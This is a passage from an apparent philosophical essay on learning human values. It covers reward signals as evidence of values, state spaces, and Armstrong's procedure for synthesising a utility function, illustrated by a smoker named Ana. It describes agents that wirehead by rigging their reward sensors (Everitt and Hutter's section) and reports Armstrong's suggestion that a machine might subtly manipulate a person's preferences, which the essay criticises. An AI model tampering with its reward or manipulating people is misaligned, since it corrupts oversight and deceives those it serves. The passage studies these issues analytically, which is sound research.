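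John Wentworth and David Lorell start from remarks of this kind in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They distinguish learning from learning about something. Any system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, even if nothing inside it represents them. A scientist learns about something because she has a representation of it, which she corrects in response to evidence. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their own values in the scientist's sense. They suggest that the evidence is the reward signal, the brain's own feedback about how good or bad something is, since what to want does not follow from facts about the outside world.

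In one example, someone eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys the taste, so she raises her estimate of how much she values them. Then she hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers her estimate. Someone tells her they are healthy. She already believes she values health, so her estimate rises again without any new reward signal. Finally, she reflects that insects in her mouth would disgust her whatever her values were, and she reverses part of the earlier reduction.

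Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose disgust follows 90% of the time if she really disvalues escamoles and 10% of the time if she doesn't. If the odds were even beforehand, her disgust makes it 90% likely that she does. But if an automatic aversion to insects would also produce disgust 80% of the time, whatever she values, the probability is only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82), or about 54%. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a prediction, because beliefs about values should show the usual features of reasoning from evidence if they are ordinary beliefs.

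The way people talk is decent evidence that they represent their own values, but weaker evidence that the representation refers to anything. In choice blindness experiments, people sincerely explained choices they had never made. Wentworth and Lorell themselves mention that a confused person can have beliefs about where his dog is when he has no dog.

### As real as Harry Potter

Their follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), addresses what these beliefs refer to. Their example is a television showing a strange computer-generated object, which they call a squirgle, that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will stay where it is, and discover a scratch she had missed. People can learn about Harry Potter in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell hold that a person's values are fictional in this sense, and that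 she learns about them from her reward signals as the viewer learns about the squirgle from the screen.

They write that Ana's values exist "to exactly the extent" that a compact description can treat many of her reward signals as the product of one consistent valuation. This is close to Dennett's idea of a real pattern, with reward signals in place of behaviour. They deny that the valuation corresponds to any physical object. But the pattern would exist before anyone chose how to measure it, and Ana or a researcher could be wrong about it, so on this proposal her values still have a kind of referent.

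Whether the pattern exists is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell concede that a person's reward signals may not compress well, in which case a sceptic about values "would be entirely correct". Neither of their posts reports a measurement of how well such signals compress, and making one would be hard without a long record of somebody's reward signals.

Fictional characters are also incomplete. There is no fact about how many hairs Harry Potter had on his head on his eleventh birthday, because his author never settled it. Ana's reward signals have never included a response to the pill. The best description of them might still imply one, for example if it represents her as disliking all cravings. But two equally short descriptions might fit all her signals and imply different responses to the pill. The comparison with fiction therefore suits the partly determinate view better than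 the determinate one.

In the discussion of the post, the authors accepted that some uncertainty could remain even with complete data, and compared values to the temperature of a gas. In a simple model, each component of a particle's velocity follows a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the temperature. An observer who measures *n* components can estimate the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/*n*), or 14% for a hundred components and 0.14% for a million. Some error remains even after every component is measured, and the model contains nothing else to observe, but temperature is still a useful concept. However, the temperatures consistent with the measurements are all close together, whereas two accounts of Ana's values that disagree about the pill would recommend opposite actions, and more signals of the kind she already has would not bring them closer.

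### Whether values changed or beliefs about them did

If the squirgle turns into a different one, the shortest description of the video includes two squirgles. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was there all along, one squirgle is enough, and only her beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same test to values. They count the effects of ageing and pregnancy as changes in values, because both alter people's reward signals for long periods. Someone who thinks he values power, and then finds that he hates stepping on others to get it, has probably learned about his values rather than changed them, because he would have felt the same at any earlier time if the situation had come up.

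A reader raised the harder case of rats that normally dislike salt but come to like it when their bodies lack it. The reader found it more insightful to say that the rats value homeostasis, or bodily balance, throughout than to say that their values change. The reply was that this depends on which description compresses the reward signals better.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we have 100 observations of a rat's response to salt, and we know how much salt its body contained each time. Simple valuations, such as "salt is good" and "salt is bad", take 10 bits each to describe. Specifying when the rat switches from one to the other takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, per switch. A single valuation of bodily balance, on which salt is good only when the body lacks it, takes 30 bits. With *k* switches, the description using two simple valuations takes about 20 + 7*k* bits,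 compared with 30 bits for the single valuation.

| Switches | Two valuations of salt | One valuation of bodily balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 bits | 30 bits | its values changed |
| 2 | 34 bits | 30 bits | its values stayed the same |
| 3 | 41 bits | 30 bits | its values stayed the same |

Say the rat begins to like salt at observation 60 and goes back to disliking it at observation 80. Someone who stops watching at 79 will conclude that its values changed at 60, while someone who watches to the end will conclude that they never changed. Wentworth and Lorell identify values with whatever best compresses the signals. If values were instead something separate from the signals, the first observer would just have too little data. On their account, if the rat died at observation 79, the conclusion that its values had changed would be true of it, even if its body and brain at observation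 60 were exactly like those of a rat that lived.

One could avoid this by including the signals the rat would have had if it had lived. Two identical rats would then get the same verdict. But someone would have to decide which hypothetical circumstances to include, which resembles Steiner's point that inferred values depend on the environment one considers.

The result also depends on the coding language, as simplicity did for Armstrong and Mindermann. If a physiologist's notation needed only 20 bits to express bodily balance, the single valuation would be favoured after one switch, whereas in a language that needed 60 bits it would take six. The difference between any two general-purpose languages is at most a fixed number of bits, so with enough switches every such language favours the single valuation. This helps the proposal for hunger, thirst and salt, because those needs come and go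 throughout an animal's life.

Wentworth and Lorell's examples of changes in values, pregnancy and ageing, provide far fewer switches. A new mother may have acquired new values, or she may always have valued the welfare of any child she might have. A lifetime of signals may not be enough to outweigh the choice of language in deciding between these two descriptions. Ana started smoking only once, so her signals may also be too few to settle whether starting changed what she values.

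### Corrupted signals

If the left half of the television turns solid blue, the viewer concludes that the set has broken, not that half the squirgle has become a blue rectangle. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a drug rush. People know that drugs interfere with reward signals, so a rush is better evidence of a drug than of a sudden change in values. Nicotine would presumably count as interference too, so Ana's pleasure in a cigarette would be weak evidence of what she values.

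Compression does not obviously support this conclusion. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's secret drug, two accounts fit Ana's reward signals. One lists nicotine among the things she values, and the other adds a rule that nicotine raises the signal whatever she values. The two accounts may be about equally long.

We have outside knowledge of televisions because we have seen many break and can open one up. We have some comparable knowledge of drugs. Nicotine acts on the brain directly, whether or not anything else good is happening, while pleasure at a friend's visit requires a friend. But sugar produces pleasure through taste receptors almost as directly, and few people would call a liking for sweets a malfunction. Illness raises a similar problem. A man who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill could say that the illness distorts his signals, or that what he values is singing while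 healthy.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, objects that some people say they love a drug. He distinguishes between a thing seeming good and the thought of oneself pursuing it seeming good. If both seem good, a person plans to get more and calls the desire her own. If the thing seems good but the thought of pursuing it seems bad, she describes the pull as an intrusion. The thought of pursuing it can seem bad for social reasons, so when Ana disowns her craving, she may partly be responding to what her friends think of smokers. Byrnes also describes someone who takes an allergy pill that makes him tired. He may stop treating the tiredness as an effect of the pill and decide that he just wants to forget his work and go to sleep.

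Wentworth and Lorell's side of the discussion found this mostly compatible with the proposal. Smoking and being a smoker produce different reward signals, so Ana would estimate a different value for each. That seems right, but it weakens the comparison with a broken television. If her discomfort at being a smoker is one more signal, we still need to explain why it should discredit the pleasure of smoking. A contented smoker gets the same effect from nicotine without the discomfort. Perhaps he values smoking and Ana doesn't, but then the drug's effect on the brain is not what makes a signal corrupt.

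### Reward as evidence of a true utility function

Wentworth and Lorell credit an earlier, idealised version of their model to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and say that having beliefs about our values helps us avoid wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that treating reward as evidence does not by itself prevent wireheading. In their model, an agent tries to learn a true utility function *u*\*. Its action leads to a state *s* with true value *u*\*(*s*), but the agent observes only the reward *r* = *d*ₛ(*u*\*(*s*)), where the function *d*ₛ represents any tampering. Without tampering, *r* equals *u*\*(*s*), but a rigged sensor might return 1 whatever the true value.

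They illustrate the danger with a chess-playing agent, and the same numbers apply to Ana. Suppose she considers two utility functions and thinks the first is twice as likely as the second to be the true one.

| Utility function | Probability | Not smoking | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that a drug would make every cigarette register as a reward of 1. If Ana takes the drug, smokes and accepts the reward at face value, she will rule out *u*₁ and become certain of *u*₂. She can foresee this, so she values the plan at 1 and not smoking at 0. She therefore takes the drug, even though she thinks she probably disvalues smoking. Everitt and Hutter prove that any agent of this kind ranks its actions exactly as if it were only maximising reward.

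To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions after which it expects to see each reward exactly as often as its current beliefs about *u*\* predict, a rule they adapted from a principle of Armstrong's. Given Ana's beliefs, smoking should produce a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The drug guarantees a 1, so the rule forbids it. Smoking without the drug has an expected reward of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so she doesn't smoke. Everitt and Hutter prove that the rule removes the incentive to tamper. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a rigged sensor, while the restricted agent could usually choose only unrigged ones.

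The rule needs a prior probability for every utility function, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify one robustly. They also assume that *u*\* exists, so a corrupted reward is one that differs from *u*\*(*s*). Wentworth and Lorell's account has no such function, so a corrupted signal has to be one that departs from the pattern in the other signals. But the pattern depends on which signals one includes. If a third of Ana's strongest reward signals come from cigarettes, leaving those signals out may change the pattern a lot.

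### Upbringing and rewritten rewards

Other people also influence reward signals. One reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagined a child whose friends have a puritan work ethic and who comes to feel good about dutiful work. With different parents, the same child might have learned to enjoy puzzles and dislike dutiful work. The reader also described moving to a new community and mysteriously adopting its politics within a few years. In a third case, someone's subtly wrong arguments lead a person to feel good about a falsehood, which the reader was willing to treat as an ordinary mistake in reasoning. The first two cases are harder because the reward signals really do change, yet the person may later be unsure whether she endorses the change.

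Another reader imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a device that could program new ones. He thought he would try to recreate his old excitement at solving problems and his disgust at eating bugs. His values would then determine his rewards, so it seemed they must be more than a pattern in those rewards.

The authors answered with a comparison to a messaging app. If the app's database is wiped, an engineer can restore the messages from a temporary copy, but the database is still the source of truth in normal operation. People likewise keep stored estimates of what they value, which would last for a while without new rewards. A mind that had never had values or rewards would have no reason to prefer one setting of the device to another.

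This explains how someone could keep her values after her rewards stopped, since the stored estimates came from earlier rewards. It helps less when someone wants to restore everything except one reward. The authors set aside the question of when someone should edit her rewards, but Ana faces a mild form of it, because the pill would remove both her craving for cigarettes and the pleasure of satisfying it. Her stored estimates reflect years of enjoying cigarettes and years of wishing to stop. If these do not combine into one consistent valuation, the pattern in her past signals does not settle whether she should take the pill.

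### Measuring values by "yumminess"

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth also calls the yearning that reveals a person's values "yumminess". He told a reader that the values are roughly the things in the world that trigger the feeling, not the feeling itself. His own example shows that whether the yearning appears depends on how a person imagines something. When he pictures a mathematical theory of how minds work, he first feels a mild aversion, because he has tried and failed to produce one. He feels the yearning only when he sets that aside and pictures the finished theory. If Ana imagines quitting, she might picture the first week or the years afterwards, and someone has to decide which reveals what she values.

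Byrnes replied with the example of a 12-year-old girl who adores crop tops with giant sweatpants. She got the idea from celebrities and older teenagers, but her enthusiasm is sincere. Wentworth agreed that the style is one of her values if it produces the feeling on its own. If she mostly yearns to be liked, being liked is the value. He said that once she has the feeling, it doesn't matter whether other people caused it. This also answers the objection about upbringing, but it makes a person's values quite easy for others to change. Another commenter argued that social feedback constantly trains these feelings, so the more useful question may be which influences to expose oneself to.

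One critic compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. Both yearn for something their society disapproves of, so Wentworth's account seems to treat them alike. The critic thought the two men differ in their meta-preferences, or what they want to want. The addict is right that he doesn't want to want heroin, while the gay man is mistaken about what he wants to want. This suggests that a test based on yearning also has to consider meta-preferences.

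In remarks about heroin, Wentworth wrote that drugs can already overwrite a person's values. He thought people usually want to avoid this beforehand, but he saw no particular reason for them to undo it once it has happened. In 2024, he and Lorell had compared a drug rush to a broken screen. The two positions are compatible if a single rush is interference and a lasting addiction is a change in values. But then interference becomes a value if it lasts long enough, and how long that takes depends on how one measures compression. After years of smoking, Ana's craving would probably count as a value, even if she had acquired it from an app designed to encourage smoking.

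Several commenters doubted that the strength of a feeling measures value. One pointed out that a new relationship feels yummier than one of ten years, even to someone who values the old relationship much more. Another regarded yumminess as the reward signal and reserved "values" for whatever guides people through trade-offs. Saving one's son and saving ten strangers both feel good to imagine, but a person's values show when she has to choose between them. This is a serious objection in Ana's case, because she may yearn for both health and cigarettes, and the stronger yearning at nine in the evening may not be the one she should act on.

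### Values in the way a person divides up her options

The proposals so far look for values in rewards or in the feelings that accompany them. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this leaves out how people divide an open-ended situation into a manageable set of options and outcomes, which they have to do before they can choose. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this set a state space. Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when planning lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might choose a different lunch.

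The designer of a maze-escaping machine can choose its state space by working out which simplified map leads to the most reward, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. The state space then reflects the machine's rewards and adds nothing to them. Human state spaces have other sources, such as language. In a study that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, as their languages would suggest. Memories are also slow to update, so old ways of dividing things up can outlast the values that produced them. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that tests this last idea directly.

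Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of what people value. Suppose Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. If his values are just his rewards, he fully values birds and has thought badly about windows. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps doing this, he is ambivalent about birds. Zaid, by contrast, doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring, though she is unsure whether that is intuitive.

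Aronowitz's evidence shows that state spaces can carry information about values that current rewards do not, but it doesn't show that state spaces are themselves values. French speakers presumably don't care more than Germans about changes of direction, and Hamza may just be absent-minded. But her account explains something about Ana that reward signals could miss. If Ana quits smoking, she may still plan her afternoons around cigarette breaks long after cigarettes stop being rewarding. Wentworth and Lorell could treat this as a leftover habit that isn't evidence of her present values. On Aronowitz's account, Ana would still partly value her life as a smoker. She could become consistent by changing either how she plans or what she finds rewarding, and consistency alone would not favour either change.

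## A procedure that builds a utility function, step by step

Ana's cravings, plans and statements favour different lives, so anyone who wants a single utility function for her has to combine them. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda describes a synthesis procedure that takes one person's many partial, conflicting preferences at one moment and returns one utility function. Armstrong gave the plan about a 10% chance of working as a whole and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other approaches.

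Armstrong wants an adequate function, not an ideal one. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that no single way of combining preferences is fundamental, because people contradict themselves even about how to resolve their contradictions. Any method therefore involves many choices, and he tries to write them all down. A reader can then check, at each step, whether a fact about Ana settles the choice or the designer does.

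### Finding the preferences and what they are about

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, the comparisons a person makes in her mental models. Each one varies a single thing and holds the rest fixed. For example, Ana pictures climbing the stairs at work and prefers not getting breathless to getting breathless. She also pictures the end of a long shift and prefers having a cigarette to going without. Each comparison has a weight, which is how strongly she feels about it.

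Whether Ana makes these comparisons is a fact about her. Treating them as her preferences, instead of her purchases or her reward signals, is a normative assumption, and Armstrong accepts that no fact about the world requires anyone to make it. His reason for making it is that when people lie about what they want, they usually know that what they are saying differs from what they are picturing, which suggests that the picture is closer to the real preference.

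That reason works less well for a craving, which may send Ana to the shop before she has compared anything. Armstrong suggests that automatic reactions, such as a fear of flying, could count as unconscious partial preferences, but he finds this tricky when the person doesn't endorse them. He has also changed the definition, noting in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* that his previous version could not express a model as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

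The next step is symbol grounding, working out what the parts of a mental model stand for. Armstrong proposes to do this by prediction. If researchers think that a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, but it only occurs when people are having sex, they have made a mistake. Facts about Ana mostly settle what the parts of her mental model stand for, but they can't do so where several things nearly always occur together. For example, her idea of health goes with easy breathing, a long life and her doctor's approval, and in ordinary circumstances nobody needs to know which of these she means.

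### Filling the gaps

At any moment Ana has only a few comparisons in mind, so the procedure also counts those she would make if someone asked her. Armstrong allows only the short questions he calls one-step hypotheticals. There may well be a fact about how she would answer a particular question today, but the designer chooses which questions to ask her.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, which presents an earlier version of the procedure, has an example close to Ana's. A man who has never thought about liposuction is torn between eating bacon and staying slim. He will oppose liposuction if the first description he hears begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and favour it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by...". One could introduce Ana's pill in the same two ways.

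Armstrong's solution in that version was to average the opinions the person would form in different futures, giving nearer futures more weight and excluding those in which the machine had unduly influenced the person. He wrote that the exact definition of the permitted futures was vitally important and that he had not yet established it. The one-step questions raise a smaller version of this problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a neutral description of the pill.

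The procedure then generalises by grouping similar comparisons and extending each group to every possible outcome. A fear of being mugged, for example, might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. Armstrong expected standard machine learning to work for most of this. Charlie Steiner disagreed in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, arguing in the discussion that training data do not determine how to generalise beyond them.

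Steiner used health as an example. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants her organs to stay as they are want nearly the same things. With better technology, the first might happily become a cyborg and the second would refuse. Ana's preference about the stairs fits both values. A reader suggested that a machine could list every reasonable generalisation, find the cases where they give different results and ask the person about those. This would work if Ana already had a view on mechanical lungs. Steiner doubted that people answer reliably about situations so far outside their experience.

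Some concepts may extend in only one way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong pointed out that the concept of energy had a clear successor in the theory of relativity. The everyday concept of temperature has at least two successors, the quantity physicists measure and how hot or cold something feels. The facts might therefore settle how to extend one of Ana's values but not another.

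One reader of the agenda valued positive conscious experience, but said they could not generalise this value to all outcomes without knowing which physical systems have such experiences, which is an unsolved philosophical problem. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

Moving the problem to another step does not solve it, because grounding by prediction relies on ordinary experience, where people broadly agree about who is conscious. It therefore helps little in deciding whether software or strange alien life is conscious. The reader thought that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that a machine might have to learn how they do it. If there is a fact about which systems are conscious, the reader's value is only underdetermined, and better philosophy could reveal what it implies. If there is no such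 fact, whoever decides which systems count as conscious also decides part of what the reader values.

### Putting ease and health on one scale

Suppose the earlier steps have left Ana with two preferences, one for an easy life without cravings and one for health. She can quit, smoke only at weekends or keep smoking as she does now.

| | Quit | Smoke at weekends | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 0 | 2 | 10 |
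| Health | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Sum of the raw scores | 4 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Sum after rescaling each from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| The same, with ease at a quarter of its weight | 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Carrying on smoking has the highest total when the raw scores are added. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so a point of ease and a point of health can't be compared directly. Carrying on comes first largely because the scores for ease are bigger numbers. If each preference is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, smoking at weekends has the highest total.

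Let *w* be the weight of ease after this rescaling, with the weight of health fixed at 1. The totals are then

quit = 1, weekends = 0.9 + 0.2*w*, carry on = *w*.

Quitting wins if *w* is below 0.5, weekends win between 0.5 and 1.125, and carrying on wins above that. Adding the raw scores is the same as setting *w* to 2.5. Every method that adds the two preferences together sets a value of *w*, even if only implicitly.

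Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill looked for a principled method. Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed "in a certain sense", since none of the five methods they studied was better than the others in every way. The rule that makes each function run from 0 to 1 had the best formal properties, but Armstrong prefers the mean-max rule, which sets the best outcome to 1 and the average outcome to 0. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the difference between the best and average outcomes is how much utility an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would give up to learn it.

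An average is problematic because it depends on how someone lists the options. If each item on the list counts equally, the mean-max rule gives the following results for Ana.

| Options on the list | *w* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Quit, weekends, carry on | 0.61 | weekends |
| The same, with carrying on split between two identical brands | 1.17 | carry on |
| The same, with quitting split between gum and patches that work equally well | 0.39 | quit |

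Ana is the same person in every row. The 0-to-1 rule avoids this problem because duplicates don't change the best or worst score, but adding a terrible option can change its result. Suppose the list also includes lung disease, which scores −6 for health and 5 for ease. Health scores now span ten points, as ease scores do, so a point of each counts the same and carrying on wins again. One reader objected to letting such remote possibilities determine what people do, and suggested scaling the utility functions so that a dollar is worth the same on each. The reader admitted this could give strange results for a preference that has nothing to do with money.

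Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give a mathematical argument for the 0-to-1 rule in *Relative Utilitarianism*. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no method of group choice can satisfy a certain set of conditions together. Dhillon and Mertens weaken those conditions and prove that only one method satisfies the weaker versions, which is to make everyone's utility function run from 0 to 1 and add the results. Their theorem is about combining different people's preferences, and giving two people an equal say may be fair. But Ana is weighing her own ease against her own health, and she can't decide whether the two deserve equal weight.

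Armstrong thinks a person's own exchange rate between her preferences should ultimately decide how to combine them. If Ana has a settled view of how much coughing a cigarette is worth, *w* is a fact about her and no rule is needed to set it. The experiments on prices and gambles give some reason to doubt that she has such a view.

He also found that rescaling and adding goes wrong when comparisons overlap. Say Ana prefers quitting to weekends, weekends to carrying on, and quitting to carrying on, each with weight 1. The order in the third comparison already follows from the other two, yet including it would widen the gap between quitting and carrying on. In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong instead chooses the utility function *u* that minimises

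Σ *w*ᵢ [*w*ᵢ − (*u*(Aᵢ) − *u*(Bᵢ))]², summed over all comparisons *i*,

where Ana prefers Aᵢ to Bᵢ with weight *w*ᵢ. The first two comparisons would put quitting 2 points above carrying on and the third would put it 1 point above, so the best fit is a gap of 4/3.

When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outcomes, this formula has no single answer, so Armstrong gives both groups the same average utility. The reason, given in reply to a reader, is that there is currently no information to distinguish the groups. If Ana had compared the pill only with nicotine gum and never compared either with smoking, this convention alone would determine where the pill ranked among her present options.

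### Values that may not share a scale

After rescaling, quitting smoking and carrying on both score exactly 1. The utility function therefore represents Ana as indifferent, so a slightly cheaper pack of cigarettes should make her prefer carrying on. But many people who are torn over smoking would still be torn after a small discount.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it a preferential gap when someone neither prefers one option nor likes both equally. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The options may be good and bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to say which is better. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that utility functions at best approximate human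 preferences.

They propose a three-stage model of how people decide. A person first evaluates her options by each of her values separately. She then weighs the values against one another where she can, in a way that depends on the context, and leaves the rest of the ranking blank. Finally, she acts on the incomplete ranking. Armstrong's procedure cannot leave blanks, because it assigns a number to every outcome.

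Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions. He wants to construct one because he expects it to stay stable, whereas other kinds of preferences can drift. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes someone who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and stops only on noticing that the trades go in a circle. The dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong would rather settle their preferences deliberately than leave them to that kind of accident.

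Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational agents need not have complete preferences and can still avoid exploitation. For instance, Ana could refuse any trade that would leave her with something worse than an option she had already given up. If that is right, stability is a weaker reason for filling every gap in her preferences.

Still, the experiments they cite cannot show whether more thought would close a gap in only one way. If more thought would not lead Ana to a single way of closing her gap between ease and health, no value of *w* is the true one, and a procedure that picks one adds something to her preferences. Some values would still be indefensible. For example, a *w* of 1,000 implies that she would accept almost any illness to avoid a moment of craving, which is plainly false.

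### Preferences about preferences

Ana's meta-preferences could narrow the range. Armstrong lets a meta-preference raise or lower the weights of the preferences it concerns. If Ana's wish not to want cigarettes cuts the weight of ease to a quarter, *w* is 0.25 and quitting wins. If it cuts the weight only to two-thirds, weekends still win. So someone has to measure the strength of her wish in the same units as her craving, which requires another exchange rate.

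Meta-preferences can also conflict. When Ana plans her week, she thinks her cravings should count for less, but on tired evenings she thinks she should stop making rules for herself. Suppose both meta-preferences have a weight of 0.75 and each fully rejects the other, and the planning one lowers *w* by whatever weight it keeps. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* handles such conflicts by putting the values in an order and adjusting each one's weight according to the values before it, never below zero. It then averages the results over all possible orders. It also ignores what a value implies about itself.

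If the planning wish comes first, it keeps its 0.75, *w* falls to 0.25 and quitting wins. If the tired wish comes first, it cancels the planning wish, *w* stays at 1 and weekends win. Averaging the two orders leaves the planning wish with 0.375, so *w* is 0.625 and weekends win by 1.025 to 1. Ana never asked for this compromise. Armstrong tells readers they can skip this mathematics because there is "no real insight here".

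The 2019 agenda arranges meta-preferences in levels instead, so that each one can change only those below it. This prevents loops, but someone has to decide which of Ana's two wishes is higher. Some meta-preferences don't fit on any level. For example, "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it reduces its own weight. The agenda leaves such cases unsolved.

People may have preferences about the synthesis itself. Ana might want the procedure to give her answers less weight when they vary a lot. Armstrong uses the standard method to determine how much this wish counts, so the regress stops at a method that Ana did not choose. He accepts this, comparing it to starting a racing car's design with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, then having an AI finish it.

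Another reader worried that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible, and that letting those govern their other preferences would make the result worse. Armstrong answered that he would then give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. That seems sensible, but a designer who lowers the weight of a meta-preference because it looks terrible is relying on their own values. Steiner had a related concern that people often describe ways of reasoning about their values that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

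### Whether the designer's choices matter

Armstrong hopes that different choices in the procedure will lead to futures of similar quality, even if the futures themselves differ. His example in the interview combines two theories about populations, total utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which maximises the average. A powerful machine might create a very different world from a 45/55 mixture than from an equal one. But people who hold such views are rarely sure of the exact proportions, so he argues that if one mixture avoids disaster, the other should too.

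*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with weight 20, and has weaker preferences involving the floor, with weight 12. The corresponding weights for eggs are 17 and 9. The best-fitting utility function assigns 10.46 to a cube in the right bin and −10.46 to one in the wrong bin. For eggs, the values are 8.60 and −8.60.

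Armstrong then adds a meta-preference that cubes and eggs should matter equally. Giving it a weight of 1 moves the two numbers to about 9.84 and 9.22. Reducing each weight according to how much the robot's answers vary gives 9 and 8.40. How far to apply this last change depends on a default weight for the standard method, which the robot's preferences don't supply. But all these functions have the robot put cubes in the cube bin and eggs in the egg bin, so the designer's freedom to choose among them does no harm.

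This is an easy case because the robot's preferences about the bins don't conflict. But the robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else, so the equal-average convention makes some positions on the belt better than the floor, though Armstrong thinks common sense would never give the belt a positive value. In this example, a meta-preference that only the bins should matter happens to remove the problem.

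Purple cubes are harder, because the robot could ignore them, treat them as cubes that matter less, or sort them into the spare bins between the other two. These options lead to different behaviour, and none of the preferences the robot had before seeing a purple cube favours one of them. Armstrong writes that the right extension will depend on machine learning, default choices or the robot's meta-preferences. The model also assumes that someone has already grounded all the robot's symbols. It is therefore some evidence that small changes in weights can be harmless, but it is not evidence that the choice between ways of extending a concept is harmless.

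In a post about whether the procedure could guarantee acceptable results, Armstrong concedes that he cannot define a terrible outcome, because a full definition would itself serve as a utility function. The only general standard he finds for trading off two preferences is Pareto optimality, which an option meets if no other option would satisfy one preference better without satisfying the other worse. All three of Ana's options meet this standard, so it doesn't help her choose.

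Armstrong offers other reasons for optimism. People usually mind permanently losing something precious more than missing the best possible result, so some preferences could be combined through a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. With an ordinary minimum, Ana's rescaled scores are 0 for quitting, 0.2 for weekends and 0 for carrying on, so the weekend compromise wins clearly. He also expects the future to contain so many resources that a machine could satisfy most preferences with a small share of them. And if Ana dreads a particular outcome, the synthesis includes her dread, which pushes the result away from that outcome.

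More resources alone would not settle Ana's conflict, since money can't make cigarettes good for her lungs, but the pill might. Suppose it scores 4 for health and 8 for ease. Its total is 1 + 0.8*w*, which beats quitting and weekends at every positive *w*, and beats carrying on whenever *w* is below 5. The pill therefore has the highest total at every value of *w* used above except the absurd 1,000. So Armstrong may be right that a clever enough machine will often find options that make the exact weights unimportant.

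But the 8 came from a guess about something Ana has never considered. If the first description she hears makes the pill sound like cheating, she may form a strong preference for quitting by her own efforts, and a procedure that included that preference could rank the pill lower. The result would depend less on the weights and more on how someone asked her about the pill. Armstrong's greatest fear about the project was that it would become a series of patches, and that he would stop adding them only when he couldn't think of any more problems.

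### When the person says no

Suppose the procedure concludes that Ana really prefers to smoke at weekends, and the machine tells her so. Armstrong expects most people to reject any such conclusion, because they don't like others telling them what their values are. He regards this dislike as a perfectly good meta-preference. He compares it to the self-referential sentences that the logician Kurt Gödel used to show the limits of formal systems. The preference amounts to rejecting whatever the procedure produces, so no output can satisfy it.

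*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggests a partial answer. If Ana would object equally to every result, her objection gives no reason to choose one over another, and the machine can ignore it. If she would object to some results more than others, the machine can count her objection against each result in proportion to its strength. This helps the machine choose between results, but it doesn't answer her complaint that a machine chose for her.

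Her "no" could also mean that the procedure made a mistake. She may be rejecting the answer itself, or only the way she received it. One could test this by seeing how she reacts when a friend makes the same suggestion, or when she reaches it herself after seeing the comparisons. If she accepts it then, she probably objected to the machine's role. Armstrong considers involving people in the construction so that they are more willing to accept the result.

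He also suggests that, if the function seems safe, the machine might subtly manipulate a person's preferences towards it. A reader asked why the machine should not let people change the function instead, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would rebel more and trust the machine less. Manipulating Ana would also make her agreement worthless as evidence that the procedure had described her correctly. Elsewhere, Armstrong tries to prevent the machine from influencing the preferences it is learning, and it is hard to see why that precaution should end once the function is built.

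### What the result could get wrong

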